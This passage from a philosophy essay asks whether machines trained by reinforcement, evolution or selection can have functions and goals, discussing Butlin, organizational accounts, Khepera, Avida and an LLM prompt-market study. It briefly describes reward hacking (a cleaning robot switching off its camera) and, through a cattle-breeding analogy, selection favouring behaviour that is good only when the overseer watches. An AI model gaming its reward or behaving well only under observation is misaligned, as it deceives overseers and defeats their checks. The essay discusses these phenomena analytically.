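The estimate for the coin never rises above 1, so from the second trip onwards the door has the higher estimate. But the robot has to try options with low estimates. After one coin and one trip through the door, the estimate is 0.5 for the coin and 0 for the door, so a robot that always took the option with the higher estimate would keep taking the coin. Programmers usually prevent this by making some choices random.

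If γ were 0, the estimate for opening the door would stay at 0 however often the robot opened it and pulled the lever, and the robot would settle on the coin. It would still learn from immediate rewards, but not from rewards its actions led to later. On Butlin's account, the value of γ therefore determines whether the robot can open the door for the sake of something later.

The account leaves some doubt about what the goal is. The robot's estimates changed in response to a reward signal, which came from pulling the lever, so the goal could be the signal itself or whatever pulling the lever achieves. A similar question arises about whether a frog's signal is about small, dark, moving things or about food. Butlin describes goals in terms of reward. Many researchers similarly assume that we can think of every goal as maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel,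 Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this assumption among the field's dogmas. But a selected-effects theorist need not accept it. If pulling the lever delivered parcels, and engineers kept adjusting the reward so that it followed successful deliveries, we could reasonably say that the robot's behaviour is for delivering parcels.

### What the account includes and excludes

Butlin's account doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. Some systems learn a model of their environment that predicts the state each action will lead to, and use it to look several steps ahead when choosing actions. Others play through many complete episodes and average the total reward that followed each choice. They never predict the next state, but the consequences of their actions still affect the averages. Butlin counts both kinds as agents. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023),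 Butlin argues that systems that use a model to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

He excludes some systems that researchers study alongside these. A system facing a row of slot machines may learn which one pays best, but its choices don't change the options it faces next, so it doesn't need to learn what they lead to. A route planner given a complete map can find the best way through a maze, but it hasn't learned anything, because its programmers supplied all the knowledge that makes its route good.

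These exclusions help answer a complaint in the LessWrong forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*. The post objects that researchers call anything trained by reinforcement learning an agent, which assumes an answer to which training methods produce agents. It recommends the neutral word "policy" instead. Butlin gives a reason for using "agent" and does not apply it to everything that learns from reward.

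Another challenge is that the boundary between a system and its environment can be drawn in different places. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue, from the standpoint of reinforcement learning, that whether something has agency depends on a frame of reference. We could treat the robot's estimates and the rule that updates them as a single system that learns, or treat the estimates alone as the system and the rule as something outside that changes it. If goals depended on this choice, they would depend on the observer, which the constraint rules out. Butlin's best reply is that the door's estimate rose because the door led to the lever, wherever we draw the boundary.

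Butlin's definition may also rely on attributed functions, because it requires a learning process that "functions to promote" a kind of feedback, and the programmers who wrote the process intended it to do that. He avoids this problem in a later description that doesn't mention anyone's purposes. The process must follow rules that make that kind of feedback more likely in most environments. Q-learning would meet this description even if someone had typed its code by accident.

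### Systems that have stopped learning

Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, and then use it with fixed weights. Butlin thinks such a system is still an agent, even though it can no longer learn, because whether an output is an action depends on how it came about. A robot with fixed weights still opens the door because opening it led to reward in the past. For the same reason, a new robot that can learn but acts at random is not yet an agent, and becomes one gradually.

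The difference between the learning robot and the frozen robot shows up if someone disconnects the lever. Suppose the learning robot has reached its final estimates of 10 for the lever, 9 for the door and 1 for the coin. On its first trip, the lever yields nothing, and the estimate for the lever drops to 5. On the second trip, the estimate for the door falls to 6.75, and after the sixth it is about 0.98. The learning robot now takes the coin, while the frozen robot goes on opening the door and pulling the disconnected lever forever.

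This persistence makes the frozen robot seem less like something with a goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define agents as systems whose actions and goals are always influenced by their accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment, all of which their actions influence in turn. A robot that can't change its repertoire seems not to meet this definition. Abel and colleagues list another relevant dogma, the tendency to treat learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. On that view it makes sense to stop once the solution is found, but if learning is continual adaptation, freezing a system removes something important.

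Still, Butlin's verdict is more plausible, at least for functions. A frog's prey detectors keep their function even though the frog can't learn to ignore specks of dirt. A person who became unable to form new habits would still want to eat. But the frozen robot can't notice failure and respond to it, which matters to theories on which a system must register its own errors in order to represent anything. On those theories, a frozen robot that could recognize a dead lever and change its plan would be very different from one that could not.

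### A copy with the same behaviour

Suppose engineers record what the trained robot does in each situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network, with the recorded action as the correct answer each time. The copy opens the door and pulls the lever just as the original does, but Butlin says that only the original has a goal.

His reason is that the two learned differently. The door's usefulness directly changed the original's estimates. The copy's training compared its outputs with a record of the original's behaviour and did not depend on what opening the door led to. The door's usefulness therefore explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, through its effect on the record. The same training would have taught the copy to walk in circles if the record had shown the original doing so.

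This difference affects what counts as failure. When someone disconnects the lever, the original's trip through the door no longer does what training preserved it for. The copy's trip still matches the record, so it succeeds by the standard of its own training. Similarly, the component that missed an urgent email still worked correctly as a predictor of words.

But copying can also pass on a function. Suppose villagers boil their river water because their parents did, without knowing that the custom has lasted because it prevents disease. On Millikan's account, their boiling has the function of preventing disease, even though they learned it only by imitation. Similarly, the copied robot's behaviour reproduces earlier behaviour, and takes the form it does because that earlier behaviour won rewards. So the copy's tendency to open the door seems to have the function of obtaining reward. Butlin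 could accept this and still deny that the copy has a goal, since he thinks goals need more than functions. But his claim about the copy would then be weaker than it first appears, because the copy's behaviour would be subject to the same standard as the original's.

A more practical problem is that a company may train one network and then run thousands of exact copies of its weights on other computers. Butlin says that his claims concern particular implementations, not algorithms. If only the implementation that went through the training has a goal, then most trained systems in use have none, which is hard to believe. If the copies also have the goal, then a system can have a goal without having done the learning itself, and Butlin must explain why copying by supervised learning is different.

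He could reply that an exact copy reproduces the original's estimates of 9 and 10 and the way it uses them to choose an action, whereas supervised learning may reproduce only the behaviour. This is a good reply, but it changes the basis of the verdict, because whether a copy has a goal would then depend partly on what is inside it now. A supervised copy that happened to develop similar estimates and use them in the same way would have a much better claim to a goal than one that only matched situations to actions.

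*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further in this direction by defining agency as the ability to model what would result from one's possible actions, which a system either has or lacks now. By this test, the origin of the copy's training data is irrelevant. The original and the copy are each agents if and only if they can model the results of their own actions.

A machine's history can also change while its present organization stays almost the same. Suppose the engineers now train the supervised copy by reinforcement in the same two rooms. It already behaves in the best way, so the updates may change almost nothing. Yet from then on, rewards help to explain why it keeps opening the door, since the updates would have changed its behaviour if the door had stopped leading to reward. On Butlin's account, the copy would gradually acquire a goal with almost no change inside it. Natural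 selection can likewise maintain the function of a heart for millions of years without altering the heart, by removing defective variants. But it is stranger to suppose that a robot could come to want something without any noticeable change in what it does or how it does it.

Someone who already thinks that functions depend on history can therefore defend the verdict on the copy, but the verdict gives nobody else a reason to think that they do. To a functionalist, two robots that do the same things for the same internal reasons are a counterexample to Butlin's account.

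### Goals without survival

Having a goal in Butlin's sense also requires less than what people usually mean by wanting something. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or even how an animal's purposeful behaviour differs from its habits. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, reports that in later work he distinguishes having a goal from having a desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds but sees nothing good about doing so. The man's disposition combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it is isolated from everything else he cares about and doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on radios. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, also argues that being an agent takes more than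 pursuing goals. The robot's preference for the door falls well short of a person's desire for water on any of these views.

Even so, if the case for functions from training succeeds, some machines have the kind of history that the weak form of the teleological constraint requires, and Premise 3 is false for them. AlexNet's panda detector would have a normal function, and the robot would also have a minimal goal. Neither concerns keeping a machine in existence. Training preserves certain weights and behaviour, but the machine gains nothing from them. DQN acts to raise its score in a video game, but a low score does it no harm.

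A small change to the robot's second room shows how complete this separation is. Suppose that pulling the lever gives a reward of 10 and then cuts off the robot's power, and that an engineer restarts the robot for each new trial. The calculations stay the same, so the estimate for the door still rises to 2.25 on the second trip and approaches 9, and the robot learns to go through the door and shut itself down. On Butlin's account, it does this for the sake of a goal. Someone who accepts the strong form of the constraint must either deny that the robot has a goal or explain what its survival would add.

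## Whether the function must serve the machine's own upkeep

Support for the strong form of the teleological constraint comes mainly from theories on which functions need no history of selection. On these theories, a part has an organizational function if it currently helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part.

### How an organization gives its parts functions

Mossio and colleagues start from systems whose activity maintains the conditions for that same activity. They call this circular dependence closure. A heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, and the living body that results keeps the heart alive. On their account, a part T of a system S has a function if and only if:

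1. T contributes to maintaining the organization of S.
2. The organization of S helps to produce and maintain T.
3. S is organizationally differentiated, which means that it produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. A pacemaker also seems to count as useful rather than functional, since the patient's body neither built it nor repairs it.

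A candle flame shows why closure is not enough for a function. The flame sustains the combustion that produces it, because its heat keeps the temperature high enough, vaporizes the wax and creates air currents that bring in oxygen and remove waste gases. Yet few people would say that any part of the flame has a function. Mossio and colleagues attribute this to the flame producing only one structure, itself. Even if heating, vaporizing and drawing in air count as three different contributions, the flame has no separate part for each, as a body has a heart for pumping and lungs for breathing.

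Chemical complexity is not enough for function either. Mossio and colleagues describe a set of molecules that do nothing except catalyse the production of more molecules like themselves. However complicated these molecules are, they have no functions. Then some of them begin to make a different substance, which forms a membrane around the rest and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The system now produces both the molecules and the membrane, and because they maintain it in different ways, both have functions.

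This account often agrees with the selected-effects account, but the two differ about traits that became useful very recently or stopped being useful long ago. A bacterium's new enzyme has an organizational function as soon as it helps to keep the bacterium alive, while a part that stopped contributing long ago has none, even if selection once favoured it. The accounts can even differ about the sound of a heartbeat. Doctors listen to hearts to diagnose disease, and their treatment helps to keep patients and their hearts going. Mossio and colleagues accept that the sound might therefore have a secondary function within a more complex organization that includes medicine.

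They regard the connection with the present as an advantage, because a function that depends only on ancestors doesn't explain how the system works today. But it exposes them to Millikan's objection about malfunction, since a heart that has stopped pumping no longer meets condition 1. They answer that functions belong to types of part within classes of systems that share a kind of organization. Hearts keep the blood moving in animals organized like this one, so this heart is defective. The answer works well for hearts because there are so many of them. It would be harder to apply to a self-maintaining machine that was the only one of its kind, since there would be no other machine from which to learn what its broken part should be doing.

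### A bacterium, a robot and a server

Mossio and colleagues leave the functions of artifacts for later work. They allow that a non-living system could in principle meet their conditions, but say that all known examples are alive. Applying the conditions to two machines and a bacterium shows how far the machines fall short.

| Part | Does it help to maintain the system? | Does the system produce and maintain it? | Does the system produce different parts that maintain it in different ways? |
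|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium's membrane | Yes, by keeping chemicals at suitable concentrations | Yes | Yes, since it also makes enzymes, for example |
| A self-charging robot's battery sensor | Yes, if keeping the robot running counts | No, the robot only supplies it with power | No |
| A server's cooling fan | Yes, by preventing damage from heat | No | No |

When the robot's sensor detects a low charge, the robot drives to its charging dock. Without the sensor, it would soon stop. But a robot with a flat battery can stand in a cupboard for a year and work again once someone charges it, whereas most bacteria eventually break down without food, though some form spores that survive for years. The robot keeps itself running, much as a flame keeps itself burning, but it does not make or repair its sensor.

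The server has thousands of different components, but it fails the third test because it did not produce any of them. If the server is running a language model, the model's processing does not directly pass even the first test, because answering a question about French grammar does nothing to cool the processor or replace a worn-out disk.

The server's answers could contribute to its upkeep indirectly, because they earn money and the company that owns the server spends some of it on electricity, repairs and new servers. The company, including its staff and machines, might then pass all three tests, with the server as one of the parts that keep it going. Mossio and colleagues could not easily dismiss this, since they accept that the noise of the heart can gain a function through medicine. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a theory of agency based on self-maintenance can be used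 to show that groups, and systems made up of people and machines, are autonomous agents. But the server's function would then serve the company's upkeep, roughly as a membrane, which has no beliefs, serves the upkeep of a bacterium.

### Why a goal might need something at stake

An organizational function does not by itself give a system a mind, and neither does a selected one. The link to goals comes from work on agency, especially *Defining Agency* (2009) by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They define agency as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a result. Under this definition, an agent must define its own boundaries, be an active source of what it does, and regulate its activity according to norms. They think even very simple precursors of cells can meet these requirements, and they do not restrict agency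 to living things.

Something can be the source of an activity without supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and moves its wings only slightly. But those movements steer it, so gliding is something the bird does.

Barandiaran and colleagues' argument about boundaries bears most directly on machines. A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone groups them. People usually treat a robot as a single agent because its parts are fixed to one another, or because its designer judges the performance of the whole. If every agent needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as living things do.

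This resembles the regress that Koons and Pruss found in theories that base all functions on intentions, and has the same limitation. It shows only that some agents must have boundaries that do not depend on an observer, because the series could begin with living agents and later include robots whose boundaries those agents draw.

A further argument appeals to precariousness, the condition of a system that would fall apart if it stopped being active. It runs roughly as follows:

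1. A system has a goal only if some outcomes are successes or failures for the system itself.
2. Outcomes are successes or failures for a system only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
3. Therefore only precarious systems have goals.

Defenders of the strong form can use this point to respond to the example of the robot and its lever. The robot "succeeds" when it gets the reward of 10, but only because an engineer attached that reward to the lever. If she had attached it to bumping into the wall, the robot would have learned to do that instead. By contrast, a bacterium that swims away from its food will starve regardless of what anyone counts as success.

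The phrase "for the system itself" is ambiguous. If it means only that the standard of success does not depend on anyone's opinion, Premise 2 is doubtful, because a history of selection or training can also set such a standard. If it means that the outcome matters to the system, precariousness does not guarantee this, because a flame's existence depends on what it does and nothing matters to a flame. Requiring differentiated parts as well would exclude flames but not bacteria, and it is far from obvious that anything matters to a bacterium.

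Enactive theorists, who share this general approach, have tried to explain value by an organism's activity of maintaining itself. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the idea to the philosopher Hans Jonas and finds a problematic ambiguity in how its supporters define value and normativity. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, makes a related criticism of Peter McLaughlin's earlier organizational account, arguing that it depends on a value judgement that persistence is the only good and the only goal of biological systems. McLaughlin's defenders could answer, as selected-effects theorists answer Searle, that they are distinguishing success from failure without recommending either. But they would still have to explain why persistence is the standard, when organisms also do things that shorten their lives.

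### Whether machines could maintain themselves

Some biologists think machines are unlikely ever to meet these requirements. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that only cells show minimal agency. On their view, an agent must maintain itself, change its surroundings for its own benefit, anticipate outcomes, choose among options, and be able to fail. They exclude viruses, which can do nothing without a host cell, and ecosystems, which contain agents but are not agents themselves. They attribute a machine's apparent agency to the people who made it.

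They give four reasons. Organisms are precarious, because they have to find food and avoid being eaten. Each organism comes from earlier organisms, whereas a flame can start without an earlier flame. Organisms also depend on the particular materials they are made of, while the same software can run on different hardware. Finally, an artificial agent could not maintain or reproduce itself, or make its own hardware.

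The point about maintenance is the most persuasive. Robots and servers depend on people for nearly all their repairs and spare parts. A newborn baby depends on people in a different way. It needs them for food, but its own cells use the food to build and repair its body. Mossio and colleagues stress that self-maintenance does not mean independence from the environment.

The argument from materials is weaker. Arithmetic doesn't need living tissue, though only living things did it before people built calculating machines. So even if the only agents we know of are made of cells, it doesn't follow that agency requires cells. Functionalists hold that a mind, like a mousetrap, can be made of many materials, and Soto and Sonnenschein need a reason to think that agency instead requires a particular material, as diamond does. Their condition about parentage would not exclude machines forever either,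 since one generation of machines might build the next.

Their essay first appeared in an exchange on whether agency, rather than intelligence, makes machines a threat, which De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues (2019) published as *Future Threats*. Ali Hossaini, an engineer, opened the exchange. He held a similar view of agency but drew a different conclusion about machines. He argued that intelligence does not by itself motivate anything, and living things became agents long before they became intelligent. Bacteria take in energy and use it to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas a virus outside a cell is inert. Current machines pursue goals that people assign them. But Hossaini thought that engineers might build machines that gather their own energy and produce their own replacements, and that these could spread like an invasive species without being intelligent. He therefore suggested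 regulating machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings.

If Hossaini is right, premise 3 of the argument against machine minds is true under the strong form only because of how people have built machines so far. His invasive machines might have organizational functions but no beliefs, as is probably true of bacteria. They would show that a machine can satisfy the strong form, but not that satisfying it is progress toward having a mind.

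### Machines built to regulate themselves

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a more deliberate way to give machines something at stake, which was to build robots that regulate their own bodies much as living things do. They observed that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have an overarching goal of preserving themselves, which they pursue through homeostasis, keeping the body within limits it can survive.

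Man and Damasio looked to soft robotics for suitable bodies. Engineers had already made electronic skins that detect and locate damage, and soft materials that heal after being cut. A robot with such a body would be more vulnerable than a metal one but would have much more information about its own condition. Man and Damasio expected it to work better across a range of environments and to develop an equivalent of feeling, which would help it evaluate its own behaviour. Science News, in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, presented feelings as something a robot would have to develop if it could sense danger to its existence. In the paper itself, Man and Damasio wrote more cautiously that such machines might acquire something akin to feelings under certain conditions. A robot could have goals without feelings, so the regulation is the part of their proposal that bears on the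 constraint.

One of the methods they cited, homeostatic reinforcement learning, shows what regulation can look like in a program. The program measures how far the body is from a target state and rewards any action that reduces the distance. If a robot's target is a battery charge of 80%, the reward for an action is:

reward = |80 − charge before| − |80 − charge after|

With a target charge of 80%, charging from 40% to 60% reduces the distance to the target from 40 points to 20 and gives a reward of 20. Charging from 80% to 100% adds the same energy but gives a reward of −20. The value of electricity to the robot therefore depends on how much it currently needs, as the value of food does for an animal.

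But an engineer still chose the target number. If the engineer changed it to 5%, the robot would get its full reward for learning to keep its battery almost flat. Its learning would support its upkeep only while the target matched what upkeep required. Something similar can happen in animals, since evolution set their appetites, and an appetite that once kept them healthy can make them ill when food is plentiful. Unlike the robot's target, though, an animal's appetites exist because they helped keep its ancestors alive.

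In 2022, Man and Damasio, together with Hartmut Neven, put parts of the idea into practice with a neural network that classified pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. What the network recognized could raise or lower its own learning rate, and so affect its capacity to learn. When the correct labels kept changing, this link helped the network adapt, and it helped most when they changed fastest. The result supports the claim that vulnerability can be useful, but it does not make the network precarious in the sense that a cell is, because a program imposed the vulnerability and the computer would have kept working however badly the network did.

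In 2025, engineers at Columbia University came closer to meeting the second organizational condition with robots built from bar-shaped modules that link together. These robots could grow by adding modules from their surroundings or from other robots, and could shed broken ones. They assembled their own bodies, but people still had to manufacture the modules. Xenobots, which biologists build from living frog cells, seem to meet all the organizational conditions, because their cells make and repair their own components. A designed system can therefore have organizational functions. But xenobots meet the conditions because their cells were already alive, so we can infer little from them about whether a machine made of metal and silicon could do the same.

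### Stinging bees and the moons of Jupiter

Many human beliefs and desires do nothing for anyone's upkeep. Someone may believe that Jupiter has dozens of moons, or want to finish a crossword. People even die acting on their desires, as a parent might when running into a burning house to save a child. If each belief or desire had to serve the survival of the person who has it, these would not count as beliefs and desires.

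Defenders of the strong form can claim more modestly that the capacities for forming beliefs and desires must on the whole help to maintain the system. Human memory and curiosity keep people fed and out of danger, and they also let people learn about Jupiter. This reply is reasonable and parallels Papineau's explanation of desires that nobody has had before. The requirement would still exclude the robot with the lever, since none of the robot's capacities helps to maintain it.

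Worker honey bees are a problem even for the modest claim. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in its skin. Most workers leave no offspring, and much of what they do feeds or defends others. The sting's function is easy to explain on the selected-effects account, because the sting protects relatives that carry many of the same genes. On the organizational account, the sting should have no function for the bee, because using it does not maintain her.

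Mossio and colleagues face the same problem with reproductive organs, which do not maintain the animals that have them. They suggest that individuals belong to larger self-maintaining systems, such as a lineage or an ecosystem, and that reproduction has its function there, though they admit that nobody has yet worked out a proper theory of such systems. For the sting, the larger system could be the colony. Holt argues that the organizational account has a related gap because it cannot give a function to the traits responsible for apoptosis, the process by which cells in a body destroy themselves. Holt instead proposes a disjunctive account, on which a trait can function for the good of the system it belongs to or for the good of other systems of the same type.

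Either change weakens the case against machines. If a bee's brain can have functions because it serves her colony, we need a reason why a server's processing cannot have functions because it serves the company that maintains it. Holt thinks organisms serve one another in a fundamentally different way from how artifacts serve us. One apparent difference is that a bee also maintains herself, by digesting food and repairing her tissues, and a server does not. A defender could therefore require only that a system with beliefs and goals maintain itself in some way, even if its beliefs and goals serve something else. But this gives up the idea that motivated the strong form. If a bee's perception of an intruder gets its function from protecting the colony, it is unclear why she must also digest her food for that perception to be about an intruder.

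### Interests and content

Upkeep may be better suited to explaining why a system has interests, meaning that things can be good or bad for it, than why it has beliefs. A drought is bad for an oak tree, though the tree has no beliefs about the weather. The tree meets the organizational conditions as well as any animal does, so meeting them cannot be what gives an animal its beliefs. In 2014 John Basl, a philosopher who writes about the moral status of machines, used functions to explain interests of this kind. He called them teleo interests and contrasted them with psychological interests, which depend on mental capacities. With this distinction, we can ask whether a machine has interests without first deciding whether it has a mind. Basl argued that we should treat current machines as lacking psychological interests, and that nobody needs to take into account any teleo interests they may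 have.

Upkeep also does little to settle what a belief is about. Papineau's formula requires behaviour to have an end, and survival could be that end. If a bacterium swims in a certain direction when it detects sugar, and sugar keeps it alive, its internal signal might mean that there is sugar in that direction. But if survival were always the end, Amelia's desire for a drink would be a desire to survive, which Papineau rightly denies. To avoid this, we need the more specific ends that selection or learning provides.

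The same point applies to beliefs. Suppose the self-charging robot has learned a map of its building through feedback and uses it both to reach its dock and to deliver parcels. Engineers then fit a larger battery and replace it every night, so the robot no longer needs the dock. The map no longer contributes to the robot's upkeep, but it still guides the robot through the same doors, and an error in it still sends the robot into a wall. If the map was about the building before the engineers changed the battery, it is hard to believe that it no longer is.

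One way to keep part of the strong form is to apply it only to desires. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that states like knowing and remembering are easy to come by, because any physical trace can carry information for a system able to decode it, but that desires have to produce action from within. Kiefer thinks this happens only where the physical processes that keep a system going also carry out its thinking, so that the "software" survives only if the hardware does. Digital computers are built to prevent this by shielding programs from small physical fluctuations, which also lets engineers copy a program exactly from one machine to another. Even so, Kiefer doubts that the essence of agency is a drive to preserve oneself at any cost.

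Kiefer's evidence includes reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess might switch off its camera. Kiefer thinks we should expect such behaviour from a system with no motivation of its own. But cocaine also triggers the brain's reward system, and nobody concludes that people who take it have no desires. In both cases, a signal no longer tracks what it was supposed to track, which can happen whether or not the system maintains itself.

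Separating desires from beliefs in this way is also a problem for anyone who accepts Papineau's account. On that account, a belief's content depends on the desires it helps to satisfy, so a machine without desires has no beliefs either, however much information it stores. Shea's theory avoids this result because it lets learning from feedback supply the functions that content requires. But if learning can supply functions for the robot's map, a defender of the strong form has to explain why it cannot also supply them for the robot's goals.

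## What a machine's environment would have to contain

The robot that learned to pull a lever was rewarded for success but lost nothing if it failed. Someone drawn to the strong form of the constraint might drop the requirement of closure, the circular dependence between a living body and its parts, and require only that selection favoured the machine's processing because it kept the machine or its design in existence. A machine could meet that condition without making or repairing its own parts, but only in a certain kind of environment.

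### Five requirements

Imagine a hundred solar-powered robots in a desert valley where patches of shade move during the day. All have light sensors, but only some of their programs use the readings to decide where to go. Selection could give this processing the function of keeping the robots powered if the valley met five requirements.

1. The robots need something that they can run out of. If the sun shone on the whole valley all the time, robots that used their sensors would last no longer than robots that ignored them.
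2. What a robot does changes its supply. If the only threat were dust storms that darkened the whole valley at once, many robots would run out of power, but no program could do anything about it.
3. The robots receive signals that carry information about the supply. A robot without a sensor might do fairly well by moving ten metres every hour. Its habit of moving could then have a function, but it would have no processing of information about sunlight for selection to favour.
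4. Failure removes a robot or its design, and success keeps or copies it. Suppose a van collected every robot that stopped, charged it and put it back with the same program. Programs that used the sensor would spend more time running, but they would become no more common.
5. All this happens often enough for the effects of the processing, and not luck, to explain which programs remain.

As with the stronger hearts, a small advantage takes time to show. Suppose half the robots in a large population use their sensors and have a 95% chance of surviving each week, the others have a 90% chance, and copies of the survivors replace the lost robots. After one week, 51.4% of the robots use their sensors, a change that luck could easily produce among a hundred robots. After a year, about 94% use them.

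The weak form of the constraint requires less than this. If training can create functions, then parts of DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, have functions even though DQN needs nothing and cannot run out of anything. The extra requirements tie the function to the machine's own continuation. They still don't guarantee a mind, since bacteria that swim towards sugar meet all five requirements.

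### People as part of the environment

The surroundings of real machines consist largely of people, who build them, pay for them and switch them off. Their involvement does not make every resulting function an attributed one, as the rat-catching dogs showed. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler compares AI development with animal breeding. He notes that people bred cattle for docility and productivity, and that dairy cattle now give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need human management.

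Suppose a farmer never breeds from a cow that kicks her. After many generations her cattle are calm, and their calmness has a function, because calm cows left more calves. The farmer's dislike of kicking is part of the cattle's environment, just as a hawk's eyesight is part of a mouse's environment.

Gentleness can acquire a function if a farmer breeds from cows because they are gentle. It acquires none if she breeds from cows whose names she likes, even if she sincerely believes that cows with pretty names are gentler, because the names then explain which cows breed. People can therefore belong to a machine's environment as long as they respond to what the machine does. Solving customers' problems can become a program's normal function if a company keeps the program because it solves them, but not if the company keeps it only because of a famous brand name.

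The farmer may also select for the wrong trait. If she breeds from the cows she hasn't seen kick, those that kick only when she is away will breed just as well as calm ones. Selection would then favour not kicking in front of her, when she intended to breed cows that don't kick at all and thinks she has.

### Robots that evolved to return to a charger

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996) describes the closest physical experiment. It used Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. The room was dark except for a tower of small lamps in one corner, above a patch of black floor. The robot's simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled at once when the robot crossed the patch. A small neural network set the speed of the wheels based on the battery level and readings from eight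 distance sensors, two light sensors and a floor sensor.

An evolutionary algorithm supplied the network's weights. Each network controlled the robot until the battery ran out or until it had taken 150 steps. At every step it earned a score of

V(1 − i)

where V measures the speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active distance sensor, which rises near a wall. The robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. The computer added up the scores, divided the total by 150, and gave the networks with the best results the most offspring, with some random changes to their weights.

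The formula has no term for the battery or the charger, but a network that ran longer had more time to score. Floreano and Mondada put the highest overall result achievable in practice at about 0.7. A network that scored 0.7 at every step but never recharged would stop after 50 steps and finish with 50 × 0.7 / 150, or about 0.23. If it recharged in time, it could approach three times that.

After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best network brought the robot back to the patch when the battery was down to about a tenth of its charge, enough for roughly five more steps. The robot avoided the patch when its battery was full, and drove straight there from each of four test positions when it was nearly empty. When the experimenters switched off the lamps, the robot ended up circling, probably looking for the light. Once the battery was low, one unit in the network grew steadily more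 active until the robot reached the patch. The unit's activity also varied with the robot's position and the direction it faced.

On the selected-effects account, this unit plausibly has the function of helping bring the robot back before its charge runs out, because earlier networks that brought the robot back in time ran longer, scored higher and left more descendants. The experimenters built the arena and chose the scoring formula, but did not specify this behaviour or the unit that controls it.

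Survival still mattered only as a means to a high score. A robot that parked on the patch would have lived for all 150 steps and scored zero, while one that raced around for 50 steps and then died could have left offspring. Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating the experiment without a formula and copying the robots that lived longest. In the same arena, that would probably favour robots that found the patch and stayed on it, because the charger never ran out. For leaving to be worthwhile, the charger would have to run out, or the robot would have to need something else that it could get only elsewhere.

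The method also had trouble with harder surroundings. When the experimenters put obstacles in the arena from the start, the robot never learned to return regularly.

### Programs that compete for processing time

A workstation copied Khepera's networks, but the programs in Avida, a software platform for research on evolution, copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) began each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could reproduce but had no other useful ability. Copying sometimes introduced errors. Each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour, so the offspring of fast copiers tended to replace slow copiers.

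A program needed processing time to copy itself, and it could get more by reading in strings of 32 bits and performing any of nine logical operations on them. The simplest operations doubled its share of processing time. The hardest, EQU, which marks the positions at which two strings agree, multiplied the share by 32. The rewards for different operations multiplied one another, so a program that performed all nine received 2²⁵, or about 33 million, times as much processing time as an equally long program that performed none.

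EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, it never evolved, because selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which programs could build it. An environment may therefore need to reward many small successes, as well as one large one, before it can give functions to complicated processing.

In one population, the first program that performed EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each instruction in turn with a blank, and in 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU. EQU then lasted to the end of the experiment because selection removed mutants that had lost it. In later programs, the instructions that perform EQU have normal functions even on Millikan's account of direct functions, since they are copies of instructions that spread by doing the same thing. If a copying error disables one, the program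 is defective in the same way as a diseased heart.

Lenski and colleagues could also test what selection favoured by calculating how mutations would have affected the program if EQU had earned no reward. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 would have been harmful, mostly because they disrupted other operations, so the reward for EQU explains why those mutations spread.

It is less clear that the programs process information about anything they need. The strings are more like food than like signs of where food is, because they do not indicate how much processing time is available or which operation would bring more of it. Khepera's battery reading and light sensors did carry information about its supply and where to renew it. Avida is therefore the better example of natural selection in a machine, but Khepera better illustrates processing that might amount to something like a belief.

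### A market that selects prompts

Researchers have since built self-copying programs that handle money. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes one meant to exist for its own sake rather than as a tool for people. The researchers ran it in 2022 on a test version of Ethereum, a public network that stores transactions and runs programs, so it did not yet have to earn real money.

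In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied selection to agents built on a language model. All twenty agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did a sum with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

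At the start, the agents got 37% of the sums right and used about 310 tokens on each. An agent like this would pay 315 units in fines in an average round and earn 100, so it would go bankrupt after about five rounds. The charge for tokens would bankrupt it just as quickly. By the final round, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy had fallen to 10% and agents used 160 tokens per sum.

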